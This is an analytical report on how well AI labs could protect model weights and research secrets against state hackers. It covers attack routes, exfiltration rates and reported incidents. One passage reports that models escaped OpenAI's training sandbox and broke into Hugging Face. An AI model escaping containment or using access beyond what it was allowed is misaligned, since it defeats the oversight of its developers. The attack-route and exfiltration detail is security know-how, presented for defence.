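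Court documents showed that NSO kept developing ways to install Pegasus through WhatsApp after WhatsApp sued it, so the lawsuit did not deter the company much. The reduced award is less than the price of one of NSO's standard contracts. The ban may matter more, because it threatens a business that needs investors and customers. Together with the 2021 American restrictions on exports to NSO, it could make commercial spyware scarcer and more expensive, at least for governments that rely on companies with something to lose in American courts. The judgment does not affect states that make their own spyware.

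## How much can a list of successful break-ins prove?

The public knows about SolarWinds, Stuxnet, Pegasus and similar hacks because the attackers got in, somebody noticed, and somebody published what they found. A list of such cases leaves out nearly all the attacks that failed and all the successes that nobody has discovered. Omitting the failures makes attackers look stronger than they are, while omitting the undiscovered successes does the opposite, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

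### What the public record leaves out

Failed attacks rarely make news, so readers hear mostly about the companies that were breached. When a login device stops an intruder who has a stolen password, the only trace may be a line in a log. The company has little reason to publish it, and the attackers have even less.

Slayton (2017), who studies technology and security at Cornell University, also points out in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* that successful intruders rarely reveal their earlier failed attempts, although these are part of what the intrusion cost. If she is right, a break-in that looks effortless in a report may have followed years of wasted work.

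A list of successful break-ins omits those that the victim never noticed or kept quiet about. In her 80,000 Hours interview, DasSarma said of the Nvidia theft that the same thing might have happened to the company earlier without anyone knowing. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that the United States had been using cyberattacks against North Korea's missile programme, which neither government had an interest in telling the public. James Lewis, a security specialist whom the reporters had consulted, told Defense One (2017) that the story would have been better left unpublished unless the North Koreans already knew.

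Attacks that have not become public are probably not a random sample. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, studied attacks by or against the governments of America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and measured the time between each attack and the first press report. The delay depended on who the attackers were and what they did. He argues that the attacks still missing from the record probably resemble those that took longest to surface. If so, they are least likely to be the work of criminals or activists, or to be attacks that knock a system offline, which the victim notices at once. Most would then be the work of states that steal or alter information, which are the attackers a lab would worry about most.

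Much of what outsiders know about state hacking comes from security companies, which choose what to report. According to *A Tale of Two Cybers*, a study of their public reports, these companies follow only some threats and write publicly about only some of those. They favour advanced attacks on prominent victims and neglect attacks on charities and activists, who cannot pay for expensive protection. The famous cases may therefore make state hacking look more sophisticated than it usually is.

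Even so, one well-documented case can refute a claim that something is impossible. Stuxnet shows that malicious software can reach an isolated network, however many similar attempts failed. But a lab wants to know how likely its weights are to be stolen, and it can't estimate that from the famous cases without the ones missing from the list.

### The NSA and the Shadow Brokers

Rob Wiblin's second counterexample in that interview, the NSA, shows that a clean public record can be misleading. He had asked DasSarma whether any networks had, as far as anyone knew, stayed secure when people would have expected intruders to get in. Wiblin said the NSA holds a lot of sensitive information, and other countries might want to break in just to embarrass it, but "somehow they've managed to not have that embarrassment happen". DasSarma thought the agency benefited from hiring people who enjoy breaking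 into systems, since testing your own defences is one of the best ways to find their weaknesses.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a set of hacking tools online and offered to auction more. Journalists matched part of the code to a document that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. In April 2017 the group published a method the NSA had kept secret for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released a fix a month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used the method in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

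The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so somebody had probably held the tools for about three years. The public found out only because the Shadow Brokers chose to publicize the theft. A government that had stolen the same files for its own use would have kept quiet, and Wiblin's description of the NSA would still look correct.

In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group was using versions of the NSA's tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

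Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got their files. One theory is that an insider took them, and another is that an NSA hacker carelessly left them on a computer outside the agency. If either is right, Wiblin's claim about the NSA's own network could be literally true. But losing secrets through a contractor would be as bad for a lab as losing them to a hacker. In 2016 the FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking material home for about two decades, and seized about 50 terabytes of data from him. Not all of it was classified, and prosecutors did not accuse him of supplying the Shadow Brokers.

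The leak of the NSA's hacking tools is probably the best public example of a top-tier organisation losing something it guarded closely. Like algorithmic secrets, the tools are small files. But the leak doesn't show that the agency fails to keep most of its secrets, because outsiders don't know how many it has kept.

### Thirty successes out of how many?

Suppose the public knows of 30 cases in which states broke into well-defended companies. States succeeded 75% of the time if they made 40 attempts, but 10% of the time if they made 300. The list of victims would be the same in either case.

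Undiscovered successes raise the success rate. If 90 of the 300 attempts succeeded without anyone finding out, in addition to the 30 known successes, the true rate is 120 out of 300, or 40%.

A state can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one success is about 88%. The table applies the same calculation to other invented cases, all with the same 30 known successes.

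| Attempts in all | Undiscovered successes | True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 90 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 10% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 1% | 18% |

A pessimist could therefore accept that the famous cases greatly exaggerate the success rate and still expect a lab to be breached. Cutting the rate from 75% to 10% helps little against an attacker who can keep trying. To keep the total risk over 20 attempts below 10%, a lab would have to hold each attempt's chance of success to about 0.5%.

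Figures for the number of attempts are scarce. The estimates for the Exchange attacks are an exception, but they mostly concern ordinary organisations. According to Slayton, Valeriano (2017) argued in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* that researchers could estimate the odds because breaches are so public, and could also use war games. She replied that many breaches never become public and that war games are poor evidence. In 2015 she had asked an organiser of an NSA defence exercise how many attempts the intruders needed to get in. He said nobody counted, because dividing the intruders' work into separate attempts and recording each one would distract them. He also thought the exercises were too artificial to provide good data.

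### When attempts are not independent

The 88% figure assumes that a failed attempt leaves the odds of the next one unchanged. In practice defenders learn, as Google did when it redesigned its login systems after the 2009 attack. Lennart Maschmeyer, a researcher on cyber conflict, wrote in Lawfare that a victim who discovers an operation can cancel the stolen logins, fix the flaw and remove the malicious software. The attacker then has to find another way in.

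Suppose the first attempt to break into a lab has a 10% chance of success, and the lab learns enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is then about 19%, and almost all of that risk comes from the first four attempts.

That is a generous assumption, because a lab can learn only from attempts it notices. Attackers also learn from their attempts. Storm-0558's first intrusion at Microsoft, for example, may have helped it get the signing key it used later. An unnoticed attempt that misses its main target may make the next one more likely to succeed.

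The 10% average may also combine very different targets. Suppose one company in ten falls to the first attempt and the other nine withstand everything. States that tried each company once would succeed 10% of the time. But 20 attempts on one randomly chosen company would also have only a 10% chance of at least one success, because repetition would make no difference. So the same average could mean a risk of 10%, 19% or 88%, depending on how the attempts are related.

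The number of attempts is also limited, because even a leading state can run only a handful of OC5 operations. If a state aimed three of them at one lab, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 27%. But a single OC5 operation lasts years and could include hundreds of deceptive emails, several compromised suppliers and an attempt to recruit an employee. Whether that counts as one attempt or hundreds depends partly on how "attempt" is defined, which is the difficulty Slayton's contact described.

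### What Stuxnet cost each side

Slayton's reply to Valeriano grew out of a larger argument about whether attackers have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that scholars seem to lean towards the view that they do, but have reached no consensus. Slayton thinks the balance depends on the particular operation, its goal, and the skills of the two sides, so it makes little sense to say that attackers have the advantage everywhere.

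Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost. For Stuxnet, she estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Most of the attackers' money went on intelligence. Much of what engineers know about running industrial machinery is not written down, so the attackers could not get it by hacking and needed spies on the ground. She thinks the attack set the Iranian programme back by less than three months, while Langner estimated two years.

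Valeriano objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Slayton answered that people study unusual events such as Chernobyl because they matter, and that scholars had already used Stuxnet to argue for both sides. She accepted that her figures were rough and said she had done the analysis largely to show how uncertain such estimates are.

She recognised that the cost comparison matters less than it first appears. She valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year to each side. If Stuxnet cost the attackers an illustrative $300 million and Iran $30 million, the net value would be $9.7 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for the defenders, which are nearly the same. Even a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion at that rate, several times what the operation cost. So Stuxnet may have been a good bargain for the attackers even though they spent perhaps ten times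 as much as Iran.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma* gives a different reason to doubt the attackers' advantage. Hackers who want to disrupt or damage something need speed (a short time from starting work to causing the effect), intensity (severe effects or many targets), and control over the system and what happens to it. Maschmeyer argues that gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others.

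The trade-off comes from the need for secrecy. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and are easier to notice. Attacking more machines makes it more likely that a victim will discover the operation, as happened when Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz. Careful control takes time, and Stuxnet took about five years to develop.

Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, where he expected the limits to be weakest because Russia had skilled hackers, spies inside Ukrainian institutions and years of practice. An attempt to disrupt the 2014 election took three months to prepare, and the Ukrainians reversed its effects within 20 hours. An attack on the power grid in 2015 took 19 months and caused an outage of at most six hours. A second grid attack in 2016 took 31 months, and engineers undid it in 75 minutes. NotPetya took only six months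 and did lasting damage on a far larger scale, but the hackers lost control of it and it harmed many organisations they had not meant to hit.

Some of this slowness may be a choice. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American military hackers spend weeks or months on work they could do in hours, because their organisation inherited the NSA's patient habits. If so, a state that reorganised could move faster than its record suggests.

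### Does this apply to theft?

The five operations against Ukraine were all sabotage or disruption, and Maschmeyer's study explicitly excludes spying. Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher, thought the theory should cover more. He compared SolarWinds, where secrecy was paramount, with the Exchange attacks, where the hackers cared little about it. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that both were espionage and so outside the theory, but that both still depended on flaws in the victims' systems and on avoiding discovery until the hackers had got what they came for.

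Thieves need much less than saboteurs. They don't have to break anything, so they can accept low intensity and use the time saved to hide better. They also don't need to predict how a machine will behave when someone tampers with it. Of Maschmeyer's three constraints, speed probably matters most to someone stealing model weights, because if the theft took as long as Stuxnet, newer models would have overtaken the stolen one.

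Slayton's argument transfers even less well. She says that breaking into information systems is easy and fairly cheap, while causing physical effects is expensive. Smythe, in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, similarly argues that defenders have the advantage against attacks that degrade systems, and that people wrongly apply the lessons of espionage to such attacks. Both writers were warning against exaggerated fears of cyberwar. Their reasoning gives a lab some reassurance about sabotage but very little about theft.

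Slayton argues, more usefully for a lab, that attackers have mostly succeeded because their goals were simple and the defenders were badly organised. The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings about Microsoft fit this explanation well. A lab can improve its organisation and make a thief's goal more complicated by splitting access between several people or limiting how fast data can leave.

### If a state will pay almost any price

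The strongest reply to both scholars is that a state might spend whatever it takes to get an asset it considered decisive. Slayton concedes that a determined adversary may be willing to pay the cost of attacking industrial targets. If a stolen model were worth $10 billion to a state, a $1 billion OC5 operation would be worth trying at any chance of success above 10%, so a lab couldn't rely on the expense to deter it.

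Willingness to pay does not guarantee success, though. The United States presumably gave high priority to stopping North Korea's missiles, but North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile four months after The New York Times revealed the American cyberattacks. The sabotage may have caused some delay, but it did not stop the missiles. Money also cannot quickly produce more people with the rarest skills or replace a trusted insider whom the defenders have caught.

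Maschmeyer goes further and argues that hacking becomes less effective the more important and urgent the goal is, because urgency forces mistakes. He thinks it works best in "long-term, low-stakes competition". Healey suggested that states might take greater risks when more was at stake, and Maschmeyer answered that this would make the trade-off worse. That is plausible for sabotage, but a state in a hurry to steal a file might accept being caught an hour after copying it.

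A state could also do the slow work early, by placing an employee at a lab or compromising one of the lab's suppliers years before the lab trained a model worth stealing. The lab's files would change in the meantime, but the access might still work.

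## How do an AI lab's assets and weak points differ from those of the cited targets?

The cited hacks are good evidence about an AI lab only where the lab resembles the victims. SolarWinds sold software, the Exchange victims ran their own email servers, Microsoft lost a key to its customers' mailboxes, Natanz enriched uranium, and most Pegasus victims simply owned a phone. A lab also has email, suppliers, cloud accounts and staff with phones. But its most valuable possession is its finished product, a file that it must keep loaded on its servers day and night to earn money.

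### What a lab holds

Weights are in some ways the easiest of a lab's assets to guard. A lab can keep them on a few servers, and RAND points out that most people who work with a model don't need to open the file. A researcher can send the model questions through a program that returns only answers. However, weights can't stay locked in a vault, as the master keys of the internet's address system do. Customers expect answers at any hour, so copies have to sit in the memory of machines that take requests from the internet.

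Theft of weights is a concern only for models that the lab keeps to itself. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* quotes OpenAI describing unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". Once a lab publishes a model's weights, as some do, guarding its own copy no longer keeps them secret.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard because researchers have to talk about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Experts at their workshop said an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

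Training code is partly a record of these secrets. Training data matters less than one might expect, because a rival could get much of it from the same public websites and data sellers that the lab used. The exception is data that a lab makes itself, such as its staff's ratings of the model's answers.

A lab also holds its customers' data, including their questions, uploaded documents and code. This may be the most tempting target for ordinary spying. The hackers who broke into Google in 2009 wanted activists' email, and a chatbot's records could be just as revealing. SolarWinds and the theft of Microsoft's signing key are close precedents for stealing this data, because both were mostly about reading other people's correspondence. But the argument that labs could not resist a state is about weights and secrets.

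### Where it sits

RAND says a lab should protect its weights in five settings: during training, in research, in the lab's own use of the model, in the service it sells online, and on the machines of outside organisations that run their own copies. A lab has the least control over copies on other people's machines. In January 2024 the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

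AI research produces extra copies of a model's weights. During training, the system regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. RAND worries about forgotten checkpoints and copies that a researcher meant to delete. On 80,000 Hours, DasSarma advised encrypting old checkpoints and moving them to slow storage, where restoring a file takes hours and can set off an alarm.

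A large file is hard to smuggle out, but its size doesn't protect it if the owner leaves it publicly accessible. In 2023, Microsoft's AI researchers shared some training data through a link that gave access to far more than they intended. The 38 terabytes of exposed internal files, many times the size of a leading model, included backups of employees' computers, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages.

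Labs rent much of their computing power from a few large cloud companies, so they depend on those companies' security as well as their own. RAND's examples include ChaosDB, a flaw that let an outsider take over customers' accounts on Microsoft's cloud.

Algorithmic secrets are also stored on laptops, in chat programs and in shared documents. DasSarma said that the people with the most access are often the hardest to trick, but that an attacker could instead trick someone in operations or a guard who connects to the company's wireless network.

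Contractors give attackers more ways in. In 2022, attackers breached Okta, which handles logins for thousands of companies, through a customer support contractor. RAND says this gave the Lapsus$ group access to 366 companies, but that was Okta's early upper estimate. Okta later concluded that the intruders had accessed the accounts of two. Even so, a lab that uses such a service has to trust its suppliers' suppliers.

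### RAND's 38 routes

RAND's list of routes to a lab's weights is useful here because RAND did not start from the famous cases. It collected suggestions from experts and published work, then looked for evidence that somebody had used each route in practice. It kept a few routes without public evidence because several experts said they knew of real cases. It also kept some attacks on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought were likely to happen in the future. The table lists the nine categories with one real case for each. All the cases come from RAND except the last, which comes from an American criminal trial.

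| Category | Routes | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attackers got into LastPass through media software on an employee's home computer, using a flaw for which a fix had existed for more than two years |
| Stealing or guessing logins | 4 | An attacker tricked his way into Uber in 2022, including past the second login step |
| Undermining the login system | 4 | Intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch firm that vouched for websites, exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians in 2011 |
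| Going round the main defences | 3 | Tesla and hundreds of other organisations left control panels for their servers on the internet without a password |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Researchers worked out part of the weights of several OpenAI models by sending them ordinary queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | By 1947, Soviet spies could listen to conversations from 1,600 feet away with a beam of light |
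| Physical access | 7 | People posing as night cleaners fitted devices that record typing at a Japanese bank's London office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Malicious code spread through a popular free package, with 8 million downloads in about two months |
| People | 5 | Saudi Arabia paid a Twitter employee for information about its critics |

Twelve of the 38 routes rely on physical access or people. Hardly any of the operations cited as evidence that the labs could not resist a state used these routes, though journalists have reported that Stuxnet's makers had a man inside Natanz.

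RAND's experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking but very different ones about physical attacks, spies, suppliers and eavesdropping, and they agreed more about weak attackers than strong ones. RAND found eight attack routes that only the two strongest categories of attacker could probably use. Its feasibility scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, unless the route involves beating a particular defence. The scores are therefore a fair guide to what a state could do to a careless lab, but not to what it could do to a lab that had prepared for a state attack.

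For algorithmic secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six attack routes that hardly matter for weights, such as watching a building from outside. The experts at their workshop consistently ranked spying through people first. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit leaked passwords, misconfigured systems and talkative former employees, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

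### Weak points that come with AI

Some of a lab's weak points have no equivalent at Natanz or SolarWinds. Labs build on software that is young and changes quickly. RAND judges it less secure than what most software engineers are used to, and warns that even the core tools from trusted companies may not be safe. Two of its examples come close to a lab's daily work:

- PyTorch is the free software with which many labs build their models. In late 2022, somebody slipped a malicious package into a test version of it, which then copied sensitive data from the machines that installed it.
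- Ray is a program for spreading AI work over many computers, and many leading AI companies use it. Attackers used flaws in it to tamper with models, read sensitive data and steal computing time.

The attackers who got in through Ray used stolen computing time to mine cryptocurrency, which suggests they were criminals rather than a state's best hackers.

An attacker could also, in theory, work out a model's weights by asking it enough questions, because each answer carries a little information about them. RAND's experts ranged from thinking this very easy to thinking it obviously impossible. An attack of this kind on OpenAI's models recovered only a small part of their weights, and nobody knows whether a fraction of the weights would be useful to a thief.

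Labs also run code that their own models write. To train a model to program, a lab lets thousands of copies attempt tasks and run their code inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop programs from accessing anything outside it. DasSarma warned in 2022 that the industry's standard test environment had poor sandboxing, and said that nobody should let a new model run arbitrary code with network access.

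Labs were still getting this wrong in 2026. Models had got out of OpenAI's training environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let the models download software packages from the internet, as programmers do, and apparently nobody was watching them. Joshua Saxe, who was Meta's technical lead for AI security before co-founding a security company, blamed a "grad-student computer-science-lab culture" around the security of training runs. He said on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that people at the labs had worked sixty-hour weeks since ChatGPT came out in 2022, under great pressure to release the next model before their rivals.

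Saxe said he could not speak directly about what had happened inside the other labs, so his account of labs other than Meta is second-hand. He also founded a business that presumably gains when people worry about security. He was talking about the teams that train and test models, who may be much sloppier than the people who guard the weights. But his description resembles Aschenbrenner's from two years earlier, which came from a different lab.

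Poor sandboxing that lets a model escape its training environment onto the internet may also let an intruder send stolen data out. Saxe thought that basic, well-known practices would have stopped the escapes. This supports the claim that labs with their current security would lose to a state, but counts slightly against the claim that they would lose whatever they did.

### How the cited operations compare

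The table compares each of the best-known operations with the closest equivalent that could happen to a lab. It rates the similarity separately for algorithmic secrets and for weights, because the ratings differ.

| Operation | Nearest route into a lab | Fit for secrets | Fit for weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | A tampered update to a program or free package that the lab installs | Close | Partial | Labs install a lot of outside code on the machines where researchers work, but weights take further steps to reach and far longer to copy |
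| Exchange attacks | A flaw in a server program that the lab runs and leaves open to the internet | Partial | Poor | Mailboxes contain talk about research but no weights, and a lab can keep such servers off the internet |
| Stolen signing key | A forged identity at the cloud company that the lab uses | Close | Partial | Labs rely on the same few cloud companies, but the key opened only mailboxes and a lab can put more locks on its weights |
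| Stuxnet | An infected device that a contractor plugs into an isolated network | Poor | Poor | Researchers mostly work on connected machines, and Stuxnet had to get a small program in, not a large file out |
| Pegasus | A researcher's phone | Close | Poor | A phone picks up messages and conversations, but the weights are not on it |

Of the cited hacks, SolarWinds is the most relevant to AI labs. A company could protect itself from the Orion backdoor by keeping one server off the internet, but an AI lab would find it much harder to do without outside code. RAND cites a count in which 48% of the open-source projects examined had at least one known high-risk flaw, and a lab's software combines many open-source projects. The PyTorch compromise was a smaller attack of the same kind in the lab's own supply chain.

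The signing key case should worry labs most. OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud for years, and a state that can pose as any user of a cloud service doesn't have to attack the lab itself. Whether such a key would give access to the stored weights depends on the lab's other defenses. RAND's SL3 measures include requiring more than one person to approve sensitive access. A lab can also encrypt the weights with keys kept in special hardware, so that a forged login gets the thief only an encrypted file. The machines that run the model still have to decrypt the weights, and protecting them during use is one reason the experts were so keen on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip is working on it. RAND thought in 2024 that this would be feasible soon but wasn't yet ready for real services.

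The Exchange attacks are the weakest comparison among the computer break-ins, because the hackers tried tens of thousands of organisations and broke into those that were exposed. A lab that ran no mail server of its own would not have been vulnerable to them. But many technology companies have left something exposed, as Tesla did with its control panels.

Stuxnet is a poor comparison today because few labs have isolated their systems as thoroughly as Natanz did. The comparison would be much better if a lab reached SL5 and put its weights on an isolated network, since contractors would still need to get in. Isolation is also hard to maintain. One expert told RAND that automatic tests of classified networks, which should have no link to the internet, find about 300 unintended connections a year. Stuxnet was sabotage, so it also resembles an attempt to spoil a lab's training run unnoticed. The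 attacker would need to know the lab's systems nearly as well as Stuxnet's makers knew the centrifuges.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

None of these five operations required the attackers to remove one particular, enormous file. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) fills about a terabyte if the lab stores each number in eight bits. Sending a terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. A 10-megabyte document, which is large enough for a detailed description of how a lab trains its models, takes 80 seconds at the slower speed.

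The slower speed gives defenders time. The State Department noticed that Chinese hackers were reading its email after about a month, and Microsoft found the Russians in its executives' mailboxes after six or seven weeks. If those intruders had been copying weights at 1 megabit a second, they would have copied at most about half a terabyte before the victims caught them. At 100 megabits a second, they could have copied a one-terabyte file more than 30 times. But a speed limit wouldn't help a victim that took four years to notice, as Kaspersky did with the spyware on its employees' phones.

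At least one lab has started to impose a limit like this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of stricter protections for one of its models, describes preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic expected to tighten them until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before being detected. It designed the protections mainly against skilled attackers who don't work for a state, so it was not claiming to be safe from a state.

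RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that legitimate users would barely notice them. Others thought they didn't work and would badly disrupt a lab's business. Invented but plausible numbers show how both groups could be partly right.

Suppose a lab's models send customers a trillion tokens a day. At about four characters per token, that is roughly four terabytes, or an average of 370 megabits a second. A limit on the lab's total traffic would have to be higher. A thief who managed to hide stolen data in this traffic, increasing it by a tenth, could remove a terabyte in two and a half days.

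The lab could limit each machine instead. If it spread the work over 1,000 servers, each would send less than 0.4 megabits a second on average, and the lab could cap each one at 1 megabit. An intruder who controlled one server would still need 93 days, but one who controlled all 1,000 would need a little over two hours. So the limit works well against an intruder who controls only a few servers, but badly against one who has taken over the system that manages them all, as a top-tier state would try to do. This is presumably why RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, out of reach of anyone who has taken over the software.

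Thieves can also make the file smaller. Storing each number in four bits instead of eight usually makes a model slightly worse, but it would cut the 93 days to about 46. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed copy of this kind. Smaller models would take even less time to steal. Saxe mentioned a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters that could probably run on his laptop. In four-bit form, it would take up about 16 gigabytes, which a thief could send out at 1 megabit a second in a day and a half. If labs learn to put more ability into smaller files, limits on outgoing traffic will protect them less.

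None of this does much to protect algorithmic secrets. To make that 10-megabyte document take 93 days to send, a lab would have to limit the connection to about 10 bits, or roughly one character, a second. No one could work on a connection that slow, and the researcher who wrote the document could still explain it to someone in conversation.

### What a thief could do with the goods

Thieves can't always use what they steal. DasSarma thought they would struggle to exploit Nvidia's chip designs. She pointed out that rivals could already dissolve a chip's casing in acid and study the circuits under a microscope, and had almost certainly done so. AMD already sold chips comparable to Nvidia's, but AI developers used them less because their software was worse. In her view, the easiest way to beat Nvidia would be to hire its engineers.

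Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) make a similar argument about weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. Before the First World War, Germany quickly learned to build battleships like Britain's. China has had a much harder time matching America's stealth fighters, even though its hackers have stolen a lot of information about American aircraft. The Gillis argue that modern weapons have become so complex that having the plans is no longer enough to copy them. A manufacturer also needs suppliers, test facilities and the experience of people who have solved thousands of small problems, often without writing down the solutions.

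A chip design or an aircraft plan is a set of instructions for making something, but weights are the finished product, so labs have more reason to worry about theft. Stealing weights is more like stealing the finished aircraft, except that the owner still has it and the thief can make as many copies as he likes. All the engineers' experience has already gone into the weights.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the best evidence that people can run copied weights without the developer's engineers, data or thousands of chips. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered the model to approved researchers, somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network. Within days, a programmer had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. RAND calls the leak irreversible, because a company can't recall a file that strangers have copied.

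Larger models need more equipment, but Saxe said that somebody could now buy a machine for their bedroom that runs a model with a trillion parameters, "pretty close to the frontier". Such a machine would serve one person or a small team, which would be enough for a team of hackers or weapons designers. A state would need data centres full of chips to give a stolen model to its whole civil service. The thieves could also remove the lab's safeguards by retraining the model, which takes far less computing power than the original training.

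Algorithmic secrets are closer to the aircraft plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without chips, data and skilled engineers could still sell the secrets to someone who has all three. The secrets can also stay valuable for longer. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times the computing power to train an equally good model. A country that can't buy enough of the best chips would benefit a lot from closing that gap.

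The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much good methods can do for a developer with fewer chips. It trained models that rivalled leading American ones on several tests, and reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of one model. That figure excludes earlier research, and analysts think DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, so it had the people and machines to use a new method. Most states that could mount an OC5 operation against a lab could probably find a similar company at home.

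A stolen model also goes out of date, so a state that wanted to keep up with the lab would have to steal each new model, or steal the methods and train its own. It would need to stay hidden in the lab's network for years, as the SolarWinds hackers tried to do with their victims, and the lab would have many chances to find it. But a state that wanted only one ability, such as help finding zero-days, might need to succeed only once.

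## What have states been reported to do against AI labs so far?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading AI model. Reported incidents include a Google engineer copying thousands of pages of confidential documents, several attacks on OpenAI, and a campaign by Chinese companies to copy American models by querying them. Labs rarely announce attacks that fail, so this list is incomplete.

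Each case in the table has two grades, one for the evidence that it happened and one for the evidence that a state was behind it, because the first is often strong when the second is weak. A court finding gets the strongest grade because the other side has had a chance to challenge the evidence. Government agencies usually withhold the evidence behind their statements. Companies are more believable when they report embarrassing facts than when they report reassuring ones.

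| Case | Best evidence that it happened | State involvement |
|---|---|---|
| A Google engineer copies documents about AI data centres, 2022–23 | Court finding | Alleged by prosecutors, but the judge found too little evidence |
| An intruder reads an OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Press report with unnamed sources | None suspected by OpenAI |
| Hackers send OpenAI staff infected emails, 2024 | Company disclosure | Suspected, since OpenAI thought the group was based in China |
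| Six Chinese companies copy the abilities of American models, 2024–26 | Official statement | Alleged, but only that the government probably knew |
| OpenAI runs a tampered version of axios, a free software package, 2026 | Company disclosure | Alleged by Google, which blames a North Korean group |
| A second tampered package affects OpenAI, 2026 | Company disclosure | None known |
| A security firm's testers reach OpenAI's private code, 2026 | Press report | None |
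| Chinese spies already have the run of American labs | Assertion | Alleged |

### The engineer who copied Google's documents

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres it uses for AI. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential documents to a personal account on Google's cloud service. According to the 2024 indictment, he avoided notice by pasting the material into the notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. During that year he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began to set up another, Zhisuan.

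According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages describing Google's own AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights. The documents were more like the aircraft plans the Gillis wrote about, because a rival would still have needed to make or buy the chips.

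In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). For the espionage counts, prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria found too little evidence of this from May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was copying the files, according to his order as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

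Some of the prosecution's most striking evidence came from after that period. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing power. He may not have had that aim a year earlier. Prosecutors also said he had meant to benefit two entities that the Chinese government controls.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

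Even the original verdict would not have shown that China sent Ding. A person can commit economic espionage by stealing something knowing it will help a foreign government, even if that government has never heard of him. After the verdict, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", which was more than the jury had to decide.

The case is much better evidence about Google's defences than about Chinese intelligence. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling. Twelve days later, at sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", so he seems to have thought it both deliberate and clumsy. If a clumsy thief could copy documents for a year at Google, which Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best-protected AI lab, a trained spy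 in the same job would probably have done at least as well.

Ding's case supports the claim that labs with their current defences would lose algorithmic secrets to a state. It is little evidence about weights, because his method, pasting text into a notes app, would not work for a terabyte of data.

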